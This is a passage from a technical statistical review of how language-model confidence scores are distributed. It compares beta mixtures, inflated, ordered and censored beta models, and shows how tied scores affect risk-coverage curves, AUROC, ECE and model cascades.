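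Another experiment used only 20 to 30 training answers. With 30 answers and the example's masses, only about 16 answers would lie between the two atoms, and the five mixture parameters would have to be estimated from those. The sampling method may also bias the estimated masses, because Zellinger and Thomson balanced the sample by drawing answers in pairs, one right and one wrong for each language model. In the example, calibration implies that 51% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones are at the upper atom. Counting answers in a sample with equal numbers of each would therefore give an expected mass of about 0.36 there instead of 0.45.

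Small samples also make it hard to identify the components. Schröder and Rahmann simulated 1,000 mixtures with three components, drew 200 observations from each, and tried to identify which component produced each observation. Their fitted mixtures did better than fixed cut-offs in 654 cases and worse in 337, but a few large failures made them slightly worse on average. With 1,000 observations per mixture, they did better in 810 cases and slightly better on average. Most of the large failures occurred when the data were close to uniform.

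The hypothetical example has the same difficulty. A single distribution, Beta(1.64, 0.95), has the same mean and variance as the mixture of Beta(2,2) and Beta(5,1), and their cumulative distribution functions differ by less than 0.01. With 162 answers, the observed cumulative share has a standard error of up to 0.04, so the data would rarely be enough to distinguish the mixture from the single distribution. The data determine the overall curve much better than the individual parameters, and a fit with two components is not evidence that the questions form two distinct groups.

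## How well the mixture fits, and other models for the same data

Zellinger and Thomson tested their mixture on questions they had not used to fit it, with 1,000 questions for most benchmarks. The fitted curves were usually within a few percentage points of the data, but a formal test rejected about three-quarters of them.

### The distance and the test

The test compares two cumulative distribution functions. $\hat F(x)$ is the share of test answers with a calibrated confidence at or below $x$, and $F(x)$ is the share that the fitted mixture predicts. The square root of the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the distance between them:

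$$D = \sqrt{\int \bigl(\hat F(x) - F(x)\bigr)^2\,dF(x)}$$

The $dF$ weights each confidence value by its probability under the mixture, so $D$ is a typical gap between the predicted and actual shares of answers below a given confidence. With $D = 0.04$, the mixture might predict that 30% of answers fall below a confidence of 0.7 when 34% do.

Even a perfect $F$ would have a $D$ above 0, because $\hat F$ comes from a finite sample. Where $F = v$, the variance of $\hat F$ is $v(1-v)/n$ for $n$ test answers. The average of $v(1-v)$ between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so for a continuous distribution, chance alone produces a $D$ of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$, or 1.3% with 1,000 answers.

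Zellinger and Thomson use a parametric bootstrap to judge whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. They draw 1,000 artificial data sets from the fitted mixture and compute the distance for each. The p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the distance for the real data, and they reject the mixture if it is below 5%.

The $D$ at which the test rejects a fit falls as the number of answers grows. For a continuous distribution, it is about 6.8% with 100 answers, 2.1% with 1,000 and 0.7% with 10,000, so a distance of 4% would pass with 100 answers and fail with 1,000. $D$ measures the size of an error and the p-value indicates whether it is detectable, so a close fit can still fail most tests.

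### Results for nine models

The table gives $D$ in percent, first for mixtures fitted to about 300 training answers and then for mixtures refitted to the test answers. The last row gives the number of rejections among the nine models.

| Model | MMLU | MedMCQA | TriviaQA | XSum | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 → 1.8 | 2.5 → 2.0 | 1.8 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 0.6 | 2.6 → 1.8 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
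| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.4 → 0.9 | 11.5 → 1.0 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 2.0 → 0.9 | 2.0 → 1.0 | 3.0 → 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 → 1.2 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 2.2 → 1.1 | 3.7 → 0.9 | 1.6 → 0.6 | 2.2 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 → 1.6 | 13.7 → 1.8 | 5.7 → 2.4 | 7.0 → 1.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 | 4.4 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4 → 1.5 | 11.3 → 1.1 | 2.8 → 1.7 | 2.7 → 0.6 | 3.4 → 3.1 | 3.6 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Coder | 3.6 → 1.1 | 6.9 → 1.2 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 2.0 → 2.2 | 2.8 → 1.5 | 2.3 → 1.3 |
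| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.8 → 1.8 | 7.3 → 1.6 | 4.0 → 2.8 | 4.1 → 1.4 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 3.6 → 0.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.2 → 0.4 | 6.0 → 0.7 | 0.8 → 0.3 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 2.6 → 0.9 | 2.8 → 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 → 1.1 | 10.0 → 2.4 | 4.6 → 4.1 | 2.6 → 1.3 | 3.6 → 3.0 | 6.5 → 2.1 |
| Average | 2.9 → 1.3 | 8.7 → 1.4 | 3.4 → 2.1 | 3.3 → 1.2 | 2.5 → 1.6 | 3.4 → 1.3 |
| Rejections | 7 → 2 | 9 → 0 | 7 → 4 | 6 → 1 | 6 → 3 | 4 → 0 |

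Over all 54 combinations, the average distance falls from 4% to 1.5%. Zellinger and Thomson report that the rejection rate falls from 74% to 18.5%, although their printed p-values give a rate of 72% (39 of 54) before refitting.

### What refitting separates

The mixture can fit poorly because it has the wrong shape or because 300 answers are too few to determine its parameters well. Refitting it on the test answers removes most of the parameter error, so any distance that remains is probably due to the shape. Refitting removed most of the distance, which suggests that the poor fit came mainly from parameter error.

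A rough calculation supports this reading. If the fitted curve were only as precise as the raw shares among 300 training answers, chance would produce a distance of about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{300}+\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)} = 2.7\%$$

The five benchmarks other than MedMCQA average 3.1%, which is not much more. The bootstrap treats the fitted parameters as exact, so it counts this noise as misfit. The 74% therefore overstates how often the shape is wrong.

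The 18.5% is probably too low. A curve fitted to the test answers lies closer to them than the true distribution would, so a valid bootstrap has to refit the mixture to every artificial data set. The p-values suggest that this step is missing. With 1,000 answers, a distance of 2.0% has a p-value of 0.067 to 0.077 before refitting and 0.070 to 0.085 after. The correction can be large. For a normal distribution whose mean and variance are estimated from the same data, the 5% limit on the squared distance is only about a quarter of the usual limit.

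At least one p-value also looks wrong. GPT-4o's refitted distance on MedMCQA and Llama 3.1 70B's distance on TriviaQA are both 2.4%, with the same number of questions, but their p-values are 0.315 and 0.029.

### Why MedMCQA and TriviaQA stand out

MedMCQA has by far the largest distances before refitting, but refitting brings them down to the level of the other benchmarks. The mixture can therefore fit the MedMCQA test scores, and the large distances must come from using parameters estimated from the training answers. Sampling noise is too small to explain them. If both sets of questions were random samples from the same source, a distance above 7.1% would occur about one time in 1,000, yet six of the nine models exceed 7.1%.

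The training and test questions probably differ in difficulty or content. This would also harm calibration, and MedMCQA has the highest average calibration error of the six benchmarks, at 7.4%. Refitting removes both such a shift and ordinary sampling error, so it can't distinguish between them.

After refitting, the mixture fits TriviaQA worst, with four rejections. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to easy questions, which produce a sharp peak of scores near the upper end that beta distributions may not match. But accuracy alone doesn't predict the misfit. Llama 3.2 3B was right on 63.3% of the questions and has a distance of 3.6%, while Llama 3.1 405B was right on 94.9% and has a distance of 1.7%.

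Exact ties seem to matter more. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o Mini returned certainty on 76.2% of the questions and had a distance of 0.3%, whereas GPT-4o returned it on 0.9% and had a distance of 4.1%. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 72B returned certainty on 79.4% of the questions and had a distance of 0.2%. The distance was about 3% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which rarely returned exact scores. The point mass accounts for tied scores, but the beta components have to fit any peak of scores that are only nearly tied.

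Part of this contrast comes from the distance measure. At the upper atom, $F$ and $\hat F$ both equal 1, so the atom adds nothing to the integral, however large it is. If the mixture puts 76% of answers at the atom and the test data have 60% there, with the same shape below it, $D$ is 4.5%. If those shares were instead spread over a narrow peak without ties, $D$ would be 9.2%. The p-values account for this because the artificial data sets contain the same atom, but distances for models with large atoms are not directly comparable to distances for models without them.

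Zellinger and Thomson tested only their own mixture, so we can't tell from these results whether another model, perhaps a simpler one, would do better. Statisticians have developed several models for proportions that include exact zeros and ones. Most are regressions, in which the distribution depends on other information $x$. For confidence scores, $x$ could be the subject of a question or the type of prompt.

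### Inflated beta models

Ospina and Ferrari's inflated beta distribution has the same structure as the mixture, but its atoms are always at 0 and 1, with probabilities $w_0$ and $w_1$. A single beta distribution with mean $\mu$ and precision $\kappa$ describes the scores strictly between 0 and 1.

Liu and Kong (2015), in *zoib*, turn this into a regression. Let $p$ be the probability of a 0 and $q$ the probability of a 1 among scores that aren't 0, so that $w_0 = p$ and $w_1 = (1-p)q$. Then

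$$\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p} = x^\top a,\quad \ln\tfrac{q}{1-q} = x^\top b,\quad \ln\tfrac{\mu}{1-\mu} = x^\top c,\quad \ln\kappa = x^\top d$$

The four sets of coefficients are unrelated, so a change of subject could make exact 1s more common while lowering the scores that are below 1. Multiple-choice token probabilities can't reach 0, so the version with a single atom is enough for them. Ospina and Ferrari (2011) develop that version in *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models*.

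This freedom requires data at the boundaries. Kim, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression*, fitted three models to the reading scores of 44 children. Only children without dyslexia had perfect scores, so the inflated model's boundary coefficient for dyslexia was imprecise, at −15.5 with a standard deviation of 10.3. The model's mean squared error was 0.070, against 0.011 for a censored model. The same problem would arise if a language model returned no exact 1s in some subjects. The MMLU test set has about 27 questions per subject, so if 5% of scores were exactly 1, a quarter of the subjects would have none by chance. Liu and Kong's software offers priors that pull coefficients towards 0, which would reduce the instability.

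### Ordered beta regression

Kubinec, in *Ordered Beta Regression*, ties the ends and the middle to one underlying scale. With $\eta = x^\top b$, the logistic function $\sigma$ and two cut points $k_1 < k_2$, the probabilities are

$$P(y=0) = 1-\sigma(\eta-k_1),\qquad P(y=1) = \sigma(\eta-k_2)$$

The remaining probability, $\sigma(\eta-k_1)-\sigma(\eta-k_2)$, goes to a beta distribution with mean $\sigma(\eta)$.

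Suppose $k_1 = -3$ and $k_2 = 2$. For a hard subject with $\eta = 1$, the scores strictly between 0 and 1 average 0.73, and 27% of all scores are exactly 1. For an easier subject with $\eta = 2$, the average is 0.88 and the share of 1s is 50%. In this model, anything that raises the average of the scores between 0 and 1 must also produce more 1s and fewer 0s.

In 10,000 simulated data sets, Kubinec's ordered model used half as many effective parameters as the inflated model (14 against 28) and estimated the effects of $x$ with a tenth of the variance. But the simulated data came from the ordered model, so the comparison measures its advantage only when its assumption is true.

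The assumption may fail for yes/no confidence. Training that widens logit gaps pushes some scores towards 0 and others towards 1, but a single $\eta$ can't make both 0s and 1s more common. Kubinec notes that the cut points could differ between groups, which would allow this but add parameters.

Without $x$, the two approaches are the same distribution. Any $\mu$, $w_0$ and $w_1$ correspond to one set of values in the ordered model:

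$$\eta = \ln\tfrac{\mu}{1-\mu},\qquad k_1 = \eta - \ln\tfrac{1-w_0}{w_0},\qquad k_2 = \eta - \ln\tfrac{w_1}{1-w_1}$$

A histogram of one language model's scores therefore can't distinguish the two. That requires seeing how the scores change with the subject, prompt or some other variable.

### Censored models

A censored model assumes that a hidden value $Y^*$ can pass the ends of the scale and that the recorded score stops there:

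$$Y = \max(\min(Y^*,1),0)$$

Every score of 1 contributes the probability $P(Y^* \ge 1)$ to the likelihood, and every score strictly between 0 and 1 contributes a density. If $Y^*$ is normally distributed, economists call this the two-limit tobit model.

Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses*, let $Y^*$ follow a beta distribution stretched from $-u$ to $1+u$. With $F_B$ as the ordinary beta distribution function, the masses are

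$$P(Y=0) = F_B\!\left(\frac{u}{1+2u}\right),\qquad P(Y=1) = 1-F_B\!\left(\frac{1+u}{1+2u}\right)$$

For Beta(3,1), $F_B(v) = v^3$. Setting $u = 0.29$ gives an upper mass of 0.457, the same as GPT-4o Mini's on MMLU, and a lower mass of 0.006. The two beta parameters and $u$ also determine the density between the ends, so changing the size of either mass changes the rest of the curve. The model approaches an ordinary beta distribution as $u$ approaches 0, and the censored normal as $u$ grows. Their final model averages over $u$, which is given an exponential distribution with an estimated mean.

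Kosmidis and Zeileis applied it to the share of tokens that 570 students or pairs of students invested in a lottery. Of these, 5.3% invested everything and 1.5% invested nothing. The model's Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was 167.7, compared with 173.0 for the censored normal (lower is better).

With larger atoms, the censored normal can fit badly. Ospina and Ferrari compared it with their inflated model on three data sets and judged from plots that it fit clearly worse each time. One set gave the share of the population living near the coast in 223 countries, and the inflated model's fitted masses were 0.11 at 0 and 0.41 at 1. Their published estimates for the censored normal imply masses of 0.10 and 0.43, so it matched the data quite well at both ends. The poor fit must come from the values in between, because their distribution is U-shaped and a normal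 curve can't reproduce that shape.

### Why squeezing is a poor repair

Many analysts avoid the ends by moving all scores slightly inward and fitting an ordinary beta distribution. The usual formula, from Smithson and Verkuilen, is

$$y' = \frac{y(n-1)+0.5}{n}$$

A score of 1 becomes $1 - \frac{1}{2n}$, which is 0.9983 with 300 observations and 0.9995 with 1,000. Liu and Kong point out that this only moves the point mass. It also makes the fit depend on the sample size, because the beta likelihood contains $\ln(1-y')$, which for a score of 1 keeps falling as $n$ grows.

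The table shows the effect in a made-up case. 45.7% of scores are exactly 1, the rest follow Beta(1, 2/3), and the analyst fits Beta(1, $b$) to the squeezed scores. The true share of scores above 0.9 is 57% in every row.

| Number of answers | Value that replaces 1 | Fitted $b$ | Predicted share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.9983 | 0.27 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.23 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 0.999995 | 0.16 | 70% |

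More data normally bring an estimate closer to the truth, but here the prediction passes the true value and continues towards 100%.

Squeezing also distorts conclusions about what affects the scores. In Kubinec's simulations, regressions on squeezed data gave an effect the wrong sign 25.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for ordered beta regression. Kosmidis and Zeileis varied the amount of squeezing on the reading scores, where 13 of the 44 children scored 1. The evidence that dyslexia changed the effect of IQ ranged from weak to strong, depending on the amount of squeezing.

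Kim and colleagues propose stretching the beta distribution slightly beyond 0 and 1 and cutting off the excess. They describe the result as having finite mass at 0 and 1, but the formula gives a finite density there, so the probability of a score of exactly 1 is still 0. With their settings, a score of 1 enters the likelihood almost as if it were 0.9999999978. This amounts to squeezing the scores by a fixed amount, so the result no longer depends on sample size but still depends on an arbitrary constant.

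### Choosing a model by the cause of the ties

Kosmidis and Zeileis recommend modeling values at the ends of the scale with separate processes when something distinct produces them, and using censoring when one process produces all the values. Ties in confidence scores have causes of both kinds.

Rounding of token probabilities is a form of censoring, but the hidden value is the logit gap, and no hidden probability exceeds 1. If float32 arithmetic produces the ties, every gap above a limit $c$ of about 16.6 gives the same score. With normally distributed gaps of mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the size of the atom is

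$$P(\text{score} = 1) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An atom of 45.7% would put the average gap just below the limit, at $m = 16.6 - 0.11s$. A normal curve may be the wrong shape for the gaps, but the principle holds for any continuous distribution. By contrast, Zellinger and Thomson's calibration treats all the gaps behind these ties as equal.

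The censoring explanation is unusually easy to test, because researchers can still recover the gap from the log probabilities of the alternative tokens. They could fit the censored model to the rounded scores and compare its predictions with the actual gaps above 16.6.

Inflation is more suitable when a score of 1 is a separate kind of response. For example, a sampling filter may leave only one token, which then gets a probability of 1, or a model may write "100" as a stock phrase without placing its confidence on a scale. Analysts should remove zeros that stand for missing values before fitting any of these models.

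Verbalised numbers need point masses at several values inside the range. Each language model uses so few different numbers that a table of their frequencies is the simplest description. A rounding model, which treats each reply as a rounded version of a continuous hidden confidence, needs fewer parameters. Ospina and Ferrari mention one by Lesaffre, Rizopoulos and Tsonaka, in which the log-odds of the hidden value are normally distributed. With a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 1 and rounding to the nearest 5, it puts 17% of replies at 90, 43% at 95 and 25% at 100. These shares are plausible, but the model doesn't account for Qwen3-32B skipping 80 on SST-2.

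Ordered logistic regression, from which Kubinec borrowed the cut points, avoids this problem by estimating the boundaries between the numbers:

$$P(Y\le c_j) = \sigma(k_j-\eta)$$

Only numbers that occur in the data get a category, so Qwen3-32B's eight values on SST-2 would need seven cut points. The model still assumes that higher numbers express more confidence. If the digit probabilities are available, Merdjanovska and colleagues' averaging method gives nearly continuous scores, so a beta distribution may be reasonable again.

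A good fit is weak evidence about the cause, because different causes can produce the same distribution. Direct observations, such as the logit gaps or the settings of the sampling filter, are more informative.

### A comparison on language-model confidence

No published study appears to have compared these models on language-model confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a beta distribution without point masses, but it does so to describe how different readers interpret the confidence expressed in one response. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) applies ordered beta regression to language models, with the share of an internal representation as the outcome.

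A useful comparison would start with raw scores, because where a point mass sits after calibration depends on the calibration method. It would include GPT-4o Mini on MMLU and Qwen2.5 72B on GSM8K, which both have large point masses, and Llama 3.1 405B, which has almost no scores of exactly 0 or 1. Researchers can also inspect Qwen's logits. The candidate distributions would be the two-component mixture, inflated beta, ordered beta, extended-support beta and a censored normal on the logit gap. For verbalised confidence, the candidates would be a frequency table, a fixed rounding rule and ordered logistic regression.

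Every candidate model should use the same training and test questions and the same additional variables, including the subject. The main measure would be the average log-likelihood of the test answers. With shared test questions, researchers can compare two models by taking the difference in log-likelihood on each question. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 1,000 questions give a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect an average difference of 0.02 or 0.03.

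The likelihoods being compared must also measure the same thing. In Kubinec's reanalysis of an index of voting rights, ordinary linear regression had the best held-out likelihood, even though it predicted values outside the possible range. Its likelihood at 0 and 1 was a density, which can exceed 1, whereas the models with atoms gave those values probabilities of at most 1. Kosmidis and Zeileis compare likelihoods only between models with atoms at 0 and 1.

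Dividing the scale into fixed bins would make all the candidates comparable. Each would be rated by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bin containing the test score. The bins should be narrow near 1, where most scores lie. For models with atoms, a second calculation could give the exact value 1 its own bin. Binning would also avoid the need to convert the censored normal's density from the logit scale to the probability scale.

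The subject-level data would further test the ordered and inflated models. If one scale underlies all the scores, subjects whose scores below 1 are higher should also have more scores of exactly 1. If the two are unrelated across MMLU's 57 subjects, the inflated model's extra coefficients are justified.

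## What point masses do to thresholds, rankings and calibration scores

Raising the confidence threshold for accepting answers should reduce both the number accepted and their error rate, but no threshold can separate answers with the same score. Ties also limit AUROC, make ECE depend on the choice of bins, and make cascades, in which one model passes low-confidence questions to another, harder to tune.

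### Gaps in the risk–coverage curve

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of answers that the threshold accepts, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives 450 of its answers a score of exactly 1. Of those 450, 405 are right. The other 550 scores all differ. A threshold of 1 accepts the 450 tied answers, so coverage is 45% and risk is 10%. Lowering the threshold adds the other answers one at a time, and any higher threshold accepts nothing. The risk-coverage curve therefore has no points between 0% and 45% coverage, and an operator can't set a threshold that accepts only the most confident 20% of answers.

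How a rule treats scores equal to the threshold also matters. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) keeps an answer if its score is at or above the threshold, whereas Zellinger and Thomson require a score above it. The two rules are equivalent for continuous scores, but in the example, a threshold of 1 accepts 450 answers under the first rule and none under the second.

Random tie-breaking can fill the gap. Accepting each tied answer with probability 20/45 gives an average coverage of 20%, but the expected risk stays at 10%, because a random part of the tied group is on average as accurate as the whole. The curve is therefore flat from 0% to 45% coverage, and showing fewer answers within that range doesn't lower their expected error rate. The answer to the same question may also be accepted on one run and rejected on the next.

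A tie can also occur further down the ranking. Suppose $n$ answers score higher than the tied group and $e$ of them are wrong, while the group itself has $m$ answers, of which $f$ are wrong. If the system accepts $k$ answers and has to cut through the group, the expected risk is

$$R(k) = \frac{e + (k-n)\,f/m}{k}$$

*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (Lee, 2025) averages over ties in this way, though for predictions about databases of linked facts. The mean of $R(k)$ over all $k$ is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), a common summary measure where lower is better.

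Software that sorts the scores and ignores ties can give a very different AURC depending on the order of the answers in the file. In the example, the average risk over the first 450 answers is 10% with random tie-breaking. It is 0.5% if the tied right answers come first and 33% if the wrong ones do. The AURC of the same scores can therefore differ by almost 0.15.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed nearly flat as lower-confidence questions were dropped for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 80B Think, which had high confidence on nearly every question. Random tie-breaking in a very large tied group would produce this pattern. In contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% on the 30% with the highest confidence.

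DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 55.1% at the same coverage, which implies that the most confident 30% of its answers contained 92% of its errors. The model may really be more confident when it is wrong, but the same result could occur if many answers had tied confidence scores and the wrong ones were sorted first. Counting the ties would help distinguish the two explanations.

### How many thresholds a score offers

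Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) point out in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* that a threshold on a score with $V$ distinct values can select at most $V$ different non-empty sets of answers to accept. Across the 25 combinations of model and dataset they studied in two-label classification, verbalised confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct levels. GPT-4o Mini used only two levels on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, although its scores separated the two labels well.

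Calibration can't add confidence levels because it can't split ties, but querying the model more can. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o Mini ten sub-questions per MNLI example and combined the replies with a logistic regression, the number of levels rose from 2 to 228 on about 300 test examples, while ranking quality stayed nearly the same.

For GPT-4.1 Mini on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the number of score levels rose from 6 to 105, but the scores became much worse at ranking. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well scores separate the labels, fell from 0.953 to 0.667. Random scores would get about 0.62 to 0.66, so the extra levels were of little use.

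Sun and colleagues round scores to four decimals before counting levels. This is sensible for choosing thresholds, but it enlarges the point mass at 1 for token probabilities. With two possible tokens, the larger probability rounds to 1.0000 when the logit gap exceeds about 9.9, whereas float32 arithmetic gives exactly 1 only when the gap exceeds about 16.6.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested small models as the first stage of cascades that grade students' explanations of mathematics problems. Each model made 2,100 yes/no decisions and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 nano used 36 distinct values and had an AUROC of 0.757. Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 but had a higher AUROC, 0.857. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used three and had the lowest, 0.678.

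Cascades that started with GPT-5.4 nano or Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no detectable loss of agreement with human graders compared with using the larger model alone. No threshold achieved this for Gemini, partly because so many of its decisions tied at the maximum confidence. Its mean confidence was about 0.993, with a variance of 0.0005. If the two confidence values it gave below 1 were multiples of 0.05, about 85–90% of its decisions had a confidence of exactly 1. Burleigh tried thresholds only up to 0.99, so none of those decisions could pass to the larger model.

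### The highest AUROC that a tie allows

Ties at the top limit AUROC because each tied pair earns only half credit. Suppose a share $r$ of right answers and a share $w$ of wrong answers have the highest score. A random pair of one right and one wrong answer can then fall into four cases:

| Answers with the top score | Probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $rw$ | ½ |
| Only the right one | $r(1-w)$ | 1 |
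| Only the wrong one | $(1-r)w$ | 0 |
| Neither | $(1-r)(1-w)$ | $A$ |

Here $A$ is the AUROC among the remaining answers. It can't exceed 1, so adding up the credits gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - w + \frac{rw}{2}$$

In the example with 1,000 answers, $r$ = 405/750 = 0.54 and $w$ = 45/250 = 0.18, so the limit is 0.87. The wrong answers in the tie account for most of the reduction, because no right answer can rank above them.

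Dai and Wang describe AUROC as less sensitive than ECE to scores that take few values. It does avoid bins, but ties can limit it severely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a tied share of 68.4% with 79% accuracy, against 78% overall, gives

$$r = \frac{0.684 \times 0.79}{0.78} = 0.693, \qquad w = \frac{0.684 \times 0.21}{0.22} = 0.653$$

and a limit of 0.573, well below the reported AUROC. Averaging over question sets could distort this check, so the table repeats it for each set. It includes Qwen3-30B, the other model whose most common value was 100.

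| Model and question set | Share at 100 | Accuracy at 100 | Overall accuracy | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MMLU | 66.1% | 83% | 82% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GSM8K | 69.2% | 79% | 75% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, TruthfulQA | 69.8% | 75% | 70% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-30B, MMLU | 53.4% | 75% | 72% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B, GSM8K | 56.8% | 71% | 62% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B, TruthfulQA | 57.2% | 67% | 58% | 0.70 |

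The paper gives AUROC only as an average over the three sets, 0.79 for Gemini and 0.74 for Qwen3-30B. Both averages exceed the limit for any single set. Allowing for rounding in the published accuracies raises the limits by less than 0.03. Pooling all of Gemini's answers gives a limit of 0.62. So at least some of the published figures must be wrong.

Counting ties as full wins is one possible mistake, and it would raise the limit to $1 - w + rw$, or 0.80 for Gemini's averages. Even then, an AUROC of 0.79 would require the scores below 100 to rank right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly. The error could just as well be in the accuracies.

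A tie below the top of the scale is less harmful, because right answers can rank above it and wrong ones below it. Only the tied pairs must lose credit, so the upper limit is $1 - rw/2$. For GPT-5.2, whose most common value was 95, this limit is 0.93, so the reported 0.88 is possible.

Splitting a tie raises AUROC only if the new order of the tied answers is informative. If a finer score had an AUROC of $B$ among those answers, the overall AUROC would rise by $rw(B - \tfrac12)$. A $B$ of 0.6 would add only 0.01 in the 1,000-answer example and 0.045 with Gemini's averaged figures.

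### Why ECE depends on how the bins treat ties

Binning can change ECE even when the scores and answers stay the same. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 to 50 answers, of which 40 are right; 0.90 to 30 answers, all of which are right; and 0.60 to 20 answers, of which 12 are right.

| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One for each distinct score | 0.105 |
| Ten of equal width, with 0.90 in the top bin | 0.045 |
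| Ten of equal width, with 0.90 in the bin below | 0.105 |
| Five of equal count, tied answers evenly mixed | 0.085 |
| Five of equal count, right answers first within each tie | 0.135 |

In the second row, the answers at 0.90 and 0.95 share a bin, so underconfidence at 0.90 partly cancels overconfidence at 0.95. Whether this happens depends on which bin includes the boundary, and papers rarely report that. The problem is common with verbalised confidence because round numbers often fall exactly on bin edges.

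The equal-count bins have to split the 50 answers tied at 0.95, so the ECE depends on the order in which those answers are listed. Splitting ties can also make the ECE higher than it would be with one bin per distinct score, as the last row shows. This can't happen when ties stay together, because merging whole groups can cancel gaps between confidence and accuracy but can't increase their total.

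Zellinger and Thomson use ten bins based on deciles. GPT-4o Mini's point mass on MMLU covers 45.7% of the answers, so the 60th, 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles are all the same score. Software can split the tied answers between bins arbitrarily or merge the repeated deciles into one large bin.

Splitting a tie among raw scores of exactly 1 doesn't change the average absolute gap between score and accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so every gap has the same sign. After calibration, the gaps can have either sign, so splitting the tie can change the average.

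Suppose the 700 tied answers have a calibrated confidence of 0.90 and a true accuracy of 0.90. If they are all in one bin, sampling noise produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.9 percentage points. In bins of 153, the average gap is about 1.9 points, so splitting the answers adds roughly half a point to the overall ECE, which is small compared with the 4.7% reported for this model.

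Dai and Wang compared equal-width and equal-count bins for verbalised confidence on MMLU. With ten bins, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with equal widths and 0.051 with equal counts, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.115 and 0.078. Doubling the number of equal-width bins raised GPT-5.2's ECE to 0.102 and Llama 4 Maverick's to 0.145.

These numbers are only an illustration, because another table in the paper gives 0.07 and 0.10 for the same models and test. The equal-count figures are lower here but higher in the constructed example, so neither method consistently gives higher figures.

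A simple remedy is to give each large atom its own bin and divide only the remaining answers among shared bins. Rare values should still share bins, since the gap between confidence and accuracy for a value that occurs once is mostly noise.

### How a copula links the models in a cascade

In a cascade, ties affect both the first model's scores and how those scores vary with the next model's. When a small model has low confidence on a question, a larger one often does too, so the cascade passes the question on again. Zellinger and Thomson therefore need the joint distribution of the models' confidence scores to predict cost and accuracy for any set of thresholds.

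They build it from each model's marginal distribution and a copula, which is a joint distribution function for two quantities that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Sklar's theorem guarantees that some copula $C$ satisfies

$$P(\Phi_1 \le x,\ \Phi_2 \le y) = C\bigl(F_1(x), F_2(y)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the two models' calibrated confidences and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are their distribution functions. Zellinger and Thomson choose the Gumbel copula:

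$$C_\theta(u,v) = \exp\Bigl(-\bigl[(-\ln u)^\theta + (-\ln v)^\theta\bigr]^{1/\theta}\Bigr), \qquad \theta = \frac{1}{1-\tau}$$

Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ is the share of question pairs that the two models' scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0 gives $\theta = 1$, which makes the scores independent.

Suppose 40% of questions fall below the first model's threshold, 30% fall below the second model's, and $\tau = 0.5$. Then $\theta = 2$ and

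$$C_2(0.4, 0.3) = \exp\Bigl(-\sqrt{0.916^2 + 1.204^2}\Bigr) = 0.22$$

A three-model cascade would therefore send 22% of questions to its third model. If the models' scores were independent, it would send only 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. The second model's score falls below its threshold on 55% of the questions that reach it, compared with 30% of all questions.

For longer cascades, Zellinger and Thomson multiply such conditional probabilities, assuming that a model's confidence depends on earlier models only through the one immediately before it. They choose the thresholds that minimise the error rate plus $\lambda$ times the expected cost, where $\lambda$ is the weight the user gives to cost.

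The accuracy calculation treats calibrated confidence as the chance of being right on each question. Calibration guarantees this only on average over all questions with the same score, and an atom can combine very different questions. Suppose the second model has 450 answers tied at a calibrated confidence of 0.90. Its accuracy is 96% on the 300 easy questions that the first model keeps and 78% on the 150 that the first model passes to the second, or 90% overall. The calculation then predicts 90% accuracy on the 150 passed questions, which is 12 points too high.

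### Why point masses leave the copula undetermined

Many copulas fit the same joint distribution when scores have atoms, whereas only one fits when scores are continuous. Suppose two models each give their top score to 45% of questions. Each distribution function then jumps from 0.55 to 1, so copula values such as $C(0.8, 0.8)$ never enter Sklar's formula. If both models are below their top scores on the same 40% of questions, then $C(0.55, 0.55) = 0.40$, but $C(0.8, 0.8)$ could be anything from 0.60 to 0.80, however much data is available.

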